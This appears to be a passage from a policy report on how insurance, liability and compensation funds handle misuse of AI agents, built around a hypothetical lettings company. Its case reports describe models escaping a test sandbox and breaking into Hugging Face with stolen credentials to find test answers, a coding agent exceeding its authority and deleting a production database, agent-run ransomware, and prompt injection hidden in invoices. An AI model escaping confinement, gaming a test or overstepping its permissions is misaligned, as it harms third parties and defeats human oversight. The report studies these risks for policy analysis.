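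Many losses at once seem a greater danger with AI agents. Suppose an insurer covers 300 lettings companies, each with a $1 million limit and a 2% yearly chance of a theft that uses it up. Each year, the insurer expects six claims and needs about $6 million in premiums to pay them. If all 300 companies rent their agents from the same vendor, one flaw could cost the insurer $300 million, or 50 years of those premiums. It might respond by lowering its limits, which would leave less money for tenants.

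Liability cover can also change how a company responds to extortion. Suppose attackers copy the tenants' bank details and threaten to publish them, and the resulting claims would cost $300,000. Larkfield's liability policy would pay all but the $25,000 deductible, so Larkfield has little reason to pay a ransom. Perdikakis counts help with legal claims among the kinds of cover that make refusal cheaper. But the insurer could save money by contributing up to $275,000 to a ransom, if it trusted the attackers to keep the data private. An attacker who knew this would try to extort the insurer. Like a kidnap insurer, it has reason to refuse because paying would put its other customers at risk, but that restraint could easily fail if rival insurers pay.

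Liability insurance can also attract criminals who pretend to be victims. Siegelman and Parchomovsky describe a video in which a man pushes his motorcycle backwards into a slow-moving car and pretends to be hurt, then runs away when the driver says her dashboard camera has recorded everything. A tenant could similarly provoke Larkfield's agent into sending an abusive message and then sue, expecting the insurer to settle. Like the camera, a complete log of the conversation would record the provocation, so Larkfield and its insurer both have a reason to keep one.

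## Case reports: would AI policies pay for recorded misuse?

If Larkfield's policy excludes AI, its insurer may owe nothing for a misused AI agent, however complete the log is. Over the past year, American insurers have gained permission to exclude AI from many ordinary business policies, while a few specialists have started selling policies that explicitly cover it. No court appears to have ruled on how either kind of wording applies to a misused agent. But companies and security researchers have reported several real incidents, and for these we can work out whom the victims could sue and how an insurer would probably respond.

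### How insurers are excluding AI

Most American general liability policies are based on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) explains that in January 2026 ISO gave insurers an optional form, CG 40 47, that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code.

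This form would not affect the stolen rent, because general liability policies cover bodily injury, property damage and a list of wrongs such as defamation, not money that tenants sent to a thief. The form could matter significantly for the false eviction notices, because that list usually includes wrongful eviction. Larkfield's insurer might once have paid the tenants who moved out, but under CG 40 47 it could refuse because generative AI wrote the notices.

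W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional policies. It bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the insurer can invoke the exclusion if a claimant merely alleges that AI was involved. An allegation normally helps the policyholder by triggering the insurer's duty to defend, but here a single sentence about Larkfield's AI in the tenants' complaint could let the insurer refuse to defend the company. Leaving the sentence out would not help if Larkfield had in fact used an agent, because the exclusion also covers actual use.

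In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damages. In *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, LaPorte (2026) names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the insurers with approval. Insurers with approval may not use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained the right to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to do so. Nobody appears to have published the share of businesses whose policies now contain an exclusion.

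Insurers' caution is understandable because they have little loss history to price from, and the AI losses that CSIS lists range from the C$812 Air Canada owed its passenger to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Brokers, who have to explain the gaps in coverage to customers, are less happy. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, CEO of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty". More exclusions may follow, since Verisk confirmed in July that ISO was drafting some specifically for AI agents.

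### Policies that name AI

A small market sells affirmative AI cover. The main products differ in what they pay for:

| Seller | What the cover is for | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents, such as false statements and leaked data | Up to $50 million, tied to an audit against its AIUC-1 standard |
| Armilla | Errors and poor performance by AI models and agents | Up to $25 million |
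| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that performs worse than an agreed target | Insurer and customer must agree a measurable target first |
| AXA XL | Poisoned data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for firms that develop or deploy their own generative models |
| Cowbell | "AI Incidents" at businesses that use agents | On sale in the United States from 1 January 2027 |

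Larkfield could not use the AXA XL cover, because it rents an agent that its vendor built on another company's model. It could probably apply to Cowbell, which targets small and medium-sized businesses. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that Cowbell's definition of an AI Incident includes an agent that exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or obeys someone who manipulates it. Cowbell gives the example of a person who tricks an agent into issuing fraudulent payments.

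This policy might treat two thefts through the same company's agent differently. If a tenant poses as a flatmate and persuades the agent to send over the flatmate's deposit, the money leaves Larkfield's account, and Cowbell says it may cover funds lost through manipulation. If an outsider has the agent email new bank details to every tenant, the tenants pay the thief from their own accounts. Larkfield then loses nothing directly, so the policy would help only if it covers the tenants' claims. The claims Cowbell lists are for discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, bodily injury and property damage, not lost rent, so Larkfield would need to ask for wording that includes it.

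### Cover that nobody wrote down

Many businesses still have neither an AI exclusion nor an AI policy, so any cover they have is silent. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that this silent exposure is concentrated in cyber, directors' liability, general liability and technology policies. AIUC estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the total, but AIUC sells AI policies and so has a reason to emphasise the problem.

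Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on interviews with eight executives, found that insurers such as QBE still intend to pay when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. Coverage is less clear when there is no conventional attacker, because most cyber policies require a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, and an agent can cause a loss while using access its owner gave it.

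An outsider who logs in to Larkfield's agent with a stolen password plainly gains unauthorised access. If the outsider instead hides instructions in a contractor's invoice, the agent acts on them with its own permissions, so the insurer could dispute whether anyone broke in. The mistaken eviction notices involve no intruder. According to CSIS, a review written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how a policy defines "user", because one that counts only employees and contractors may not cover what an agent does.

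Insurers faced the same problem with hacking. In July 2019 Lloyd's of London ordered its members to state in every policy whether the policy covered cyber losses, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026). Many insurers are now explicitly excluding AI.

### Four tiers of insurability

The fullest map of this market is the study by Leung and colleagues, who sorted their 55 AI threats into four tiers:

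1. Insurers openly cover some threats, including false statements by AI, leaked data and copyright infringement.
2. Older policies may cover others by saying nothing about them. One example is an attack that runs up a company's AI bill.
3. Insurers exclude some threats from particular policies, although a specialist may insure them elsewhere. Berkley's wording excludes 39 of the 55.
4. A few threats do not fit ordinary private insurance.

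Leung and colleagues found a public position in 461 of the 1,430 combinations of threat and insurance product. Insurers appeared to cover the threat in 53% of those 461, exclude it in 20% and leave it unclear in the rest. The researchers worked mainly from marketing material and public filings, not signed contracts, and counted a threat as covered if a product page mentioned it, so they treat the 53% as an upper limit.

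The fourth tier contains three problems. One is dependence on a few AI models, which could produce thousands of claims at once. Another is an agent that can read private data, receive text from strangers and send messages out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Larkfield's agent has all three abilities, since it reads tenancy records and contractors' invoices and writes emails. Leung and colleagues think the first remedy is to remove one of these abilities, and that insurance is no substitute. They found no product that appeared to price the danger directly, so a careless design may not raise its owner's premiums.

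The remaining problem is intentional wrongdoing such as AI-washing, which no product in the study covers. American regulators accused the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions of AI-washing. An owner who has an agent invent cleaning charges also seems to be committing intentional wrongdoing that the products would not cover, although this is not one of the study's 55 threats.

Insurers treat deliberate attacks by outsiders quite differently. The study codes one such attack, hiding instructions for an agent in a document, as covered by AIUC, Armilla, Munich Re and Testudo, another specialist. Misconduct by employees falls in between. Leung and colleagues list staff use of AI tools without permission, classify it as intentional and find no product that explicitly covers it. A bookkeeper who steals through an approved agent is a different case, but Larkfield should not assume that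 cover for attacks by outsiders extends to theft by its own staff.

The available cover also matches recorded incidents poorly. In a companion paper, most of the same researchers compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, which appeared in none of the incidents. Only three covered fraud with faked video or audio, the most frequent recent threat.

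### Spies who used a commercial agent

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what CSIS describes as the first known espionage campaign that AI orchestrated. A Chinese state actor had run it.

The organisations the spies targeted are unlikely to recover anything from a foreign government. They could sue Anthropic for negligence, arguing that a reasonable developer would have detected the spying sooner. That would be hard to prove, as most negligence claims over misuse are. The liability limits in AI companies' terms would not block the claim, because a hacked organisation need not be a customer.

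The target's own cyber policy is more likely to pay. It would normally cover the cost of investigating a break-in, whatever software the intruder used. The insurer's best objection would be that the spies worked for a state, since many cyber policies exclude war and some attacks by states. If the objection succeeded, the target would bear the loss.

Larkfield would be in roughly Anthropic's position if a tenant misused its agent to cheat other people. Its best evidence would be that it had looked for misuse and acted on what it found. A maker that publishes such cases helps others defend themselves, but also gives future claimants evidence that it knew about the danger.

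### A fraud on a company's staff

No published case appears to show an employee or customer stealing through a company's AI agent. Such thefts may still not be rare, because a company that catches an employee stealing has little reason to announce it, and a careful thief would look much like an ordinary user.

The closest well-documented loss was at Arup, an engineering firm that lost $25 million in transfers from Hong Kong in 2024 after criminals imitated its finance chief's face and voice on a video call. The criminals were outsiders posing as insiders, and they deceived people rather than an AI agent.

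Arup lost its own money, so liability insurance would not apply unless someone else sued over the loss. A company in this position would turn to a crime policy, which may cover payments that staff are tricked into making. Leung and colleagues note that insurers and customers disagree about whether a faked image or voice counts as the "direct" communication that some of these policies require. An add-on for faked video may pay for the response to the attack but not for the stolen money, which the crime policy would have to cover.

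If the criminals had deceived an AI agent instead of a person, a policy like Cowbell's would fit better because it lists manipulation as a cause. Its limit would still matter, since even AIUC's $50 million maximum is only twice what Arup lost in one fraud.

### Ransomware that an agent ran

On 1 July 2026 the security firm Sysdig reported what it believes is the first extortion attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent broke into one server through a known flaw, then attacked a separate company database. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When a login failed, it found the cause and fixed it in 31 seconds, which is one reason Sysdig thinks no person was typing.

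The phrase "by itself" needs qualifying because Sysdig sells defences against such attacks, and because HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* reports Clark's later explanation that a person had set up the operation and pointed it at its targets. That person deliberately used an agent as a tool for wrongdoing, so nobody has to decide whether the software intended anything.

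The person is also unknown, so the likely defendant would be the company that owned the database, if its customers sued over lost or exposed data. The customers would have a reasonable argument, because the attack relied on years-old weaknesses and an administrator's account that anyone on the internet could reach. The agent claimed to have copied the data first, but Sysdig could not confirm this.

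A standard cyber policy would probably cover both the rebuilding and the customers' claims. The insurer might object that the company had not kept the safeguards it promised, or it might invoke an AI exclusion. Berkley's phrase "any actual or alleged use" is not limited to the policyholder's own use. If shareholders sued the directors over the attack, an insurer with that wording could therefore argue that the attacker's use of an AI agent triggered the exclusion. That would be perverse, because a company could lose its cover over a criminal's use of AI even if it had never used AI itself.

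Ransom cover would have been worthless here. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the records. An insurer that paid the ransom to save money on rebuilding would have had to pay for the rebuilding as well.

Attacks like this may become more common. CSIS quotes William Altman of CyberCube, a firm that analyses cyber risk for insurers, as saying that the cost of paying a criminal team used to limit which targets were worth attacking. If an agent can replace the team, a lettings company with $2 million in assets becomes a more plausible target.

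### Models that broke out of a test

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models, began when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment with their safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that confined them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and moved around its internal systems for most of four days.

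Meta disclosed a similar escape in August, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted to harm Hugging Face, which makes this closer to an accident than to deliberate misuse. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it would have to sue for negligence. In a California court, a new state statute would prevent OpenAI from arguing that its models had caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the flaw. Hugging Face would reply that a company testing hacking skills without safeguards should expect an escape attempt.

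OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025. Its insurer could make much the same argument as Hugging Face. If the policy excludes harm that the insured expected, and the court asks what a reasonable company would have expected, the decision to remove the safeguards would count against OpenAI, though the sealed environment would help its case. Hugging Face's own cyber insurer would have fewer grounds to dispute a claim, because somebody else's software used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. That insurer could pay for the investigation and then try to recover the money from OpenAI.

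The loss seems to have been small so far, with no reported damage to customers. CSIS reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power to improve defences for everyone, and that OpenAI had not agreed. Until it does, or a court intervenes, Hugging Face and any insurer it has must cover the cost.

In April 2026, a coding agent in ordinary use exceeded its authority and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small firm that bore the loss itself. A conventional cyber insurer might object that no one had attacked the firm. An affirmative policy covering agents that exceed their authority would fit better, but Cowbell's policy of this kind was not yet for sale.

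### Who would pay

No insurer appears to have published its decision on any of these four cases, so the table shows how the usual terms would probably apply.

| Incident | Most likely defendant | Policy most likely to respond | Insurer's strongest objection | Who would bear the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Anthropic's AI | Anthropic, though the claim would be weak | The target's cyber policy | A state carried out the attack | The target, or its cyber insurer |
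| Faked video call at Arup | The criminals, if anyone found them | The company's crime policy | A faked caller is not a "direct" communication | Arup, unless a crime policy paid |
| Ransomware that Sysdig reported | The company that owned the database | That company's cyber policy | The company lacked promised safeguards, or AI was involved | The company, its insurer and possibly its customers |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face's cyber policy, or OpenAI's liability cover | OpenAI should have expected the harm | Hugging Face so far |

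In three of the four cases, the victim's own insurance would pay first, because the wrongdoer was out of reach or liability was uncertain. Many individuals have no such insurance. If Larkfield's policy excludes AI, its tenants can claim only against Larkfield's own assets and perhaps its vendor's.

Larkfield may not be able to recover the loss from the AI developer either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms. If Larkfield had such a contract and paid $12,000 a year, it could recover no more than $12,000 of a $1.4 million theft.

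### What broad exclusion does to deterrence

An exclusion removes moral hazard. Larkfield had a $1 million policy at a flat premium, so it had no financial reason to phone tenants about changes of bank details. If the insurer now excludes AI-related losses, the calls are worth their cost again.

But this works only if Larkfield knows about the exclusion. In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) warns brokers that most of their clients have not checked. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports that the cyber insurance specialist Erin Kenneally thinks most companies don't know they have lost cover. Neither article is a survey, and Kenneally's company sells risk evidence to insurers, but the possibility is worrying. An owner who wrongly believes the insurer will pay has no more reason to make the calls than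 an insured one, and the tenants are as unprotected as if the company had never bought a policy.

Suppose the company had only $500,000 in assets when the thief took $1.4 million. Under the old policy, the insurer would pay $1 million and the company could pay the remaining $400,000. With the exclusion, the tenants would receive at most $500,000 and lose at least $900,000.

Excluding misuse from coverage does little to make a small company more careful about the largest losses, because those would bankrupt it with or without a policy. After a $10 million theft, the lack of a policy would only reduce what Larkfield's tenants recovered, from about $3 million to about $2 million.

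An insurer that will never pay for AI losses also has no reason to inspect an agent, test it or reward a safer design. But excluding AI from general liability policies removes very little existing inspection. CSIS quotes the broker Lockton Re, which said in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". A survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market found that insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI when they sold policies. The greater loss will come later, because an insurer that never receives AI claims will not learn which precautions prevent them.

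A company that loses silent cover and then buys an affirmative policy may become more careful, since the new insurer is more likely to ask how its AI agent works. Underwriters at the insurer Beazley already ask about AI governance as a condition of cover. Companies seem to want this kind of insurance. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. However, a survey answer does not commit a company to buying, and Kenneally says that most companies have not bought an AI policy.

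CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity that no one will insure is effectively prohibited. It points to the 2012 sanctions that cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Iran's exports fell sharply because nearly all major oil ports refuse uninsured ships. If the same held for AI agents, broad insurance exclusions would prevent a good deal of misuse by keeping businesses from using agents, but this would affect careful deployers as well as careless ones.

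Larkfield can go on running its agent uninsured unless its landlords or its bank insist on cover, and they may accept a general liability certificate without reading the exclusions. A company that stops using its agent is more likely to be worried about being sued than to have an owner who plans to defraud tenants. The policy already excluded the owner's fraud, so an owner who intends harm loses no cover under the new wording.

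## Policy proposals: compulsory cover, compensation funds and incident reporting

A company that loses its AI cover can usually keep running its AI agent, and its victims then depend on the company's own assets for compensation. Lawmakers could make such companies buy insurance, make them easier to sue, pay victims from a shared fund, or require incident reports. Each proposal relies on a prediction about how companies will respond, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on whether the harm comes from fraud by the owner, theft by staff or customers, an outsider taking over the agent, or a simple mistake.

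### What a bankrupt company leaves behind

The chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Several families had sued it, alleging that its chatbots encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence, or showed sexual content to their children. According to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the company agreed earlier in the year to settle five cases, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy. The families blamed the product rather than a criminal who misused it, but victims of misuse would also have trouble collecting compensation if the company they sued ran out of money.

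Character.AI reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. In August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), so its assets would have covered roughly six months to a year of losses. The company named possible lawsuit liabilities as one cause of its failure, but its chatbots also cost far more to run than they earned.

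Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so the buyer gets the business without the lawsuits, and anyone the company still owes must claim on the proceeds. In American bankruptcies, secured lenders and the costs of the case are generally paid first, and people with injury claims share what remains with other ordinary creditors. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, and the court scheduled an auction of the assets for 1 December. Nobody appears to have reported what the families will receive or how much liability insurance the company had.

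Insurance can matter a great deal here because American liability policies normally require the insurer to pay even if the policyholder goes bankrupt. But many professional and cyber policies cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. If Larkfield closed and stopped paying premiums, a tenant who discovered a stolen deposit a year later could be too late to claim. Other policies cover harm done during the policy period, no matter when the victim claims. Insurers are wary of these because, as Trout notes, asbestos exposure in the 1950s and 1960s led to costly lawsuits decades later. A law that made cover compulsory without specifying the type might protect only victims who discovered the harm quickly.

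### Compulsory cover for a few developers

Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to the few companies that build the most advanced models, and only to catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or a biological attack. Each developer would need about $2 billion of cover or more from an insurer with a strong financial rating, and the policy could not exclude these disasters. Insurers do not sell such policies today. Trout's conversations with them suggest that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. Cyber cover typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit.

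The mandate would therefore need a new insurer. Developers could form a mutual, which would return surplus premiums to them and could borrow their engineers. If they failed to agree, the government could force insurers to pool their money in a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge higher premiums. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, proposes trying the mutual first and imposing a mandate only if that fails. Either body would probably insure the whole industry, so it would not lose customers to a laxer rival and would benefit from any safety research it paid for.

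Developers could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft already use captives, but paying a claim from one only moves the loss within the group, and a subsidiary cannot discipline its owner.

Trout contrasts this plan with a broad, shallow mandate on many developers and deployers. Policies would cover everyday harms, with limits of around $100 million, and insurers could exclude catastrophes. Insurers would probably compete to sell these policies, but they would spend little effort on each customer and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives.

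### The nuclear precedent

The narrow mandate is modelled on nuclear power. When the United States first licensed commercial reactors, utilities largely refused to build them without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry cover, channelled liability to them and provided government indemnity for losses above that cover. Insurers responded by forming the pool that became American Nuclear Insurers.

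The pool priced the risk surprisingly well. A 1981 study found that its premiums implied one serious incident in about 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was much closer to the real rate. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) also describes the nuclear industry's own inspection body, which members of the industry's mutual insurer must join. That body once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by sending its unheeded warnings to the board and the federal regulator.

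It is hard to say how much insurers have contributed to the industry's safety record, because a federal regulator licenses and inspects the same plants. The insurers have also limited their own exposure. After inflation, the pool's maximum cover has barely risen since 1957.

Nuclear insurance also provides little evidence about deliberate misuse. Some of the AI catastrophes in Trout's plan, such as a biological attack, would require someone to intend harm, and insurers have a worse record with terrorism than with reactors. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded the risk or raised their prices. Trout suggests regular exercises in which insurers and the government imagine new kinds of attack, since insurers do better with dangers they have considered.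 An insurer with $2 billion at stake would have a reason to demand safeguards against terrorists, but it might not know which ones would work.

### Whether a mandate would reach Larkfield

The narrow mandate would not apply to Larkfield, and an insurer that pays only for catastrophes has little reason to care about stolen deposits. Larkfield's tenants might still benefit if that insurer made the developer's model better at ignoring instructions hidden in emails, since terrorists and people stealing rent could exploit the same weakness.

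Trout's 2024 proposal could reduce the care that deployers take. It would make the developer alone liable for a catastrophe, up to a cap, even if the developer had been careful. Suppose thieves used one flaw in a model to rob thousands of businesses, and the losses were large enough to count as a catastrophe. The developer would have a strong reason to fix the flaw. But a deployer like Larkfield would owe its tenants nothing, so it would have less reason to phone them before changing bank details, a check the developer cannot make for it.

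The case against a broad mandate is weakest for companies like Larkfield, which have few assets and mostly endanger people who did not choose to deal with them. Trout argues that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and industry, would discourage companies from taking too much risk, though Larkfield would not get a lower premium for its phone calls. Other mandates have had mixed results. Compulsory bonds appear to have made small Texas drillers safer, while compulsory motor insurance may have made some drivers less careful.

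If Larkfield's owner invented cleaning charges, compulsory cover would not pay the tenants unless the law gave them their own claim against the insurer, as British law does for people whom motorists injure on purpose. Compulsory cover might deter the owner slightly, since insurers could refuse cover after a fraud judgment.

Compulsory cover could make extortion worse, because attackers would know that Larkfield was insured. Lawmakers could limit this danger by requiring cover for harm to other people but not for ransoms.

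### Liability without a mandate

Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, that insurance does little unless companies expect to be liable. A company that will never have to pay for a harm has no reason to insure against it. Compulsory insurance would not help, because insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, not on how much harm companies do. If Larkfield's tenants could never sue over a hijacked agent, an insurer could cover the risk for almost nothing and would save nothing by asking about phone calls.

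Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for damage without telling them how to reduce it. They would let developers and business customers divide liability between themselves by contract, but those contracts would not bind outsiders such as tenants. They also oppose safe harbours, which protect companies from lawsuits in return for audits or disclosure, because a protected company has less reason to take precautions that the rules do not list.

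American rules on shared fault could undermine this deterrent. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that in four states and the District of Columbia, victims who are even 1% at fault generally recover nothing. A tenant there who paid rent into a new account without checking might lose the whole claim. In 33 other states, victims recover nothing once they are about half at fault. Haykel suggests that if a victim can show that an agent did not follow industry best practice, courts should presume the developer liable unless it proves otherwise. The same presumption could apply to a deployer that did not check changes to bank details.

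In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil also argues for punitive damages, even where nobody acted with malice or recklessness. No company could pay for the worst disasters, so a lawsuit afterwards would come too late to deter anyone. Weil would make companies pay for that risk when a smaller, related accident occurs. Suppose an escaped agent does $5 million of damage, and one such escape in 1,000 would cause $100 billion of harm that nobody could compensate. The expected uncompensated harm from each escape is then $100 million, and a court could add up to that amount in punitive damages to the $5 million.

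The sum depends on the figure of one in 1,000, which a court would have to guess. The rule would also do little about everyday misuse, because a rent theft is rarely a sign that a catastrophe is near. Courts can already award punitive damages for deliberate fraud, but those damages don't add any deterrence once the ordinary damages exceed everything the owner has.

### Paying victims without proving blame

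A no-fault fund would pay victims who showed they had suffered a covered harm, without requiring them to prove that Larkfield, its vendor or the model's developer had been careless. Haykel points to the American vaccine injury programme, which has paid out over $4 billion since the 1980s, and suggests starting with a narrow scheme, such as one for unauthorised payments by financial agents. The fund would help most after accidents like the false eviction notices, where the harm is obvious but several companies may share the blame. Haykel's examples are also mostly errors, including an agent that spent $31.43 on eggs without permission.

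Such funds raise money from the industry, often through a levy that doesn't depend on how careful each company is. If 1,000 lettings companies each faced a 2% yearly chance of a $1.4 million rent theft, the fund would pay an average of $28 million a year, or $28,000 per company. Larkfield's phone calls, which cost $15,000 a year, would save the fund an average of $28,000 a year, but Larkfield's share of that saving would be only $28. If the owner took $300,000 from tenants and the fund repaid them, each company would pay $300. Trout considers national compensation funds the form of insurance with the worst moral hazard.

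Making the levy voluntary would not solve this, because the safest companies would leave rather than subsidise the others, as Haykel warns.

The fund could instead pay first and recover the money later, as the American oil spill fund does. If it could also recover from careless deployers, the calls might be worth making again:

| What the fund does after a theft | What the calls save Larkfield each year | Worth $15,000? |
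|---|---|---|
| Pays the tenants and recovers nothing | $28 | No |
| Recovers half the loss from Larkfield | About $14,000 | No |
| Recovers the whole loss from Larkfield | $28,000 | Yes |

Without insurance against the fund's claim, Larkfield would save more than the calls cost only if it expected to repay more than about 54% of the loss. With full cover at a flat premium, it would again save nothing.

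The fund's right to recover matters even more when the owner commits the fraud, because the fund, like an insurer, could combine the tenants' small claims. How much this deters the owner depends on whether the fund detects the fraud and whether the owner still has the money. The record of the English solicitors' compensation fund is discouraging, since it recovers far less each year than it pays out. Recovering money from a thief who takes over an agent may be harder than recovering it after an oil spill, because the thief may be anonymous and abroad, while a spill can usually be traced to a ship or pipeline.

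A fund that pays without proof of blame also invites false claims. An owner could have friends pose as cheated tenants and split the payments with them. The fund would need the agent's log to check that the loss was real, and in this case the owner controls the log.

### Reporting incidents

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government collect information than rely on liability and insurers. They argue that if the United States had required companies to report cyberattacks twenty years ago, everyone would know far more about which safeguards work. They praise California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill that focused more on liability.

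The act caps its penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Penalties that small would hardly deter a large developer on their own, although victims can still sue under ordinary law. Reporting works mainly by giving insurers, courts and other companies better information, so it is likely to change behaviour slowly.

Trout also favours disclosure, but as a way to make insurance work. After American states required companies to disclose data breaches, insurers and their customers found breaches harder to hide and put more effort into preventing them. Trout also notes that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on questionnaires. The two sides disagree mostly about how well insurers can judge an individual company. Larkfield gains from its phone calls only if its insurer can see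 that it makes them, and a national database of incidents would not show this. The insurer could learn from the database that phone calls prevent thefts, which it also needs to know before offering a discount.

SB 53 does not cover Larkfield, and a similar rule for deployers would be harder to enforce. A company that reports a hijacked agent gives its victims evidence for a lawsuit, so it has a reason to hide the incident. Lawmakers could bar the use of reports in court, but that would make it harder for tenants to prove their case. They could also fine companies heavily for hiding incidents, as Michigan did with fuel tank owners who hid leaks. Schwarcz and Wolff note that victims of an attack may never learn that AI played a part in it, so even an honest company may have nothing to report.

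An owner who is using the agent to defraud tenants will not report it. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers at the companies it covers, and similar protection for deployers' staff would be more useful against such an owner than a reporting requirement. A clerk at Larkfield who noticed the agent demanding cleaning charges for flats that nobody had cleaned could then tell someone more safely.
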